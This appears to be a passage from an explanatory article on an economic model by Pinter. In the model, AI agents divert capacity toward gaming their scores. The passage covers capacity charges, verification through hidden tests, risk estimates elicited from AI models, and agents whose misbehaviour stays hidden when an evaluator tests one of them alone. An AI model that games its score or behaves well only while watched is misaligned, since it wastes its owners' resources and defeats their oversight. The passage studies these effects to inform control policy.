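Firms may also buy more AI capacity than is good for people. Each firm treats wages and the risk of disaster as given when it decides how much to buy. But when all firms expand, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, so agents divert more and increase the risk. In Pinter's one-sector example, firms install 1 unit of capacity, although welfare would be highest at 0.86.

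With two sectors, this result can reverse. In another example, agents divert 61% of capacity in one sector and only 0.25% in the other. Adding capacity to the low-diversion sector makes the other sector's product relatively scarce and raises its price, which draws agents there back to useful work. Each unit added to the low-diversion sector reduces total diversion by about 0.02 units and raises welfare, while each unit added to the high-diversion sector increases diversion by about 0.63 units. When Pinter varied how much the agents valued their scores, expanding the low-diversion sector raised welfare in 25 of 27 cases but reduced total diversion in only 14. The reversal disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other. Until someone has measured these effects, a regulator can't be sure that a charge on AI capacity in a particular sector would help.

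Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make success harder to fake. In Pinter's model, verification reduces the weight $\psi$ that the agent gives to its score. This reliably reduces diversion but doesn't always make people better off. When all firms verify more, production grows and wages rise. Useful AI work then earns less than each owner expected, and agents give up less diversion than they would have at the old wage. Firms would spend slightly too much on verification if there were no common risk of disaster, and the reduction in that risk may or may not be enough to justify spending more.

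In the model, moving money from extra capacity to verification reduces diversion and the risk of disaster. To a first approximation, useful output doesn't fall, because better control makes up for the smaller capacity. For a company choosing between more AI agents and better checks on the ones it has, this is a stronger argument for the checks than the claim that more verification is always good.

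Nobody has measured how much capacity AI agents divert in practice. To choose plausible values, Pinter asked four AI models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) for three assessments each. Their central answers imply that agents divert 1–7% of capacity, that the yearly chance of a common disaster is 0.1–1.3%, and that there is no second equilibrium. These results are weak evidence, because low diversion was largely the models' own assumption and they were in effect judging systems like themselves. The models also suggested 36 alternative scenarios, two of which imply chances of disaster of about 68% and 83%.

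### Does each AI still need to be aligned?

In both models, people can do well without perfectly aligning each system. One perfectly aligned medical AI would be enough for a doctor who could recognise it, but so would a suitable set of biased ones. Removing a biased AI from that set can weaken the guarantee. If a regulator banned A's AI for its bias, the two remaining companies would both prefer the doctor not to prescribe drug A, and no mixture of their preferences would correct for that. The guarantee would then allow her patients' average to fall from 10 to 7, the result if every patient received the wrong drug. Competition between the other two might still produce better advice, but the theorem would no longer ensure it.

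An AI agent can also have a bad objective and never act on it. In Pinter's illustration, if the weight on the score is 0.018 instead of 0.023, agents may divert nothing, because diverting the first unit would cost more in profit than it gained in score. But if the same agents expect others to divert a lot, they divert about 79% of their capacity. An evaluator who tests one of them while the rest behave well will see nothing wrong. Below a weight of about 0.017, the bad outcome disappears whatever the agents expect. Better alignment of each agent therefore still protects people, and can do so even when it is imperfect.
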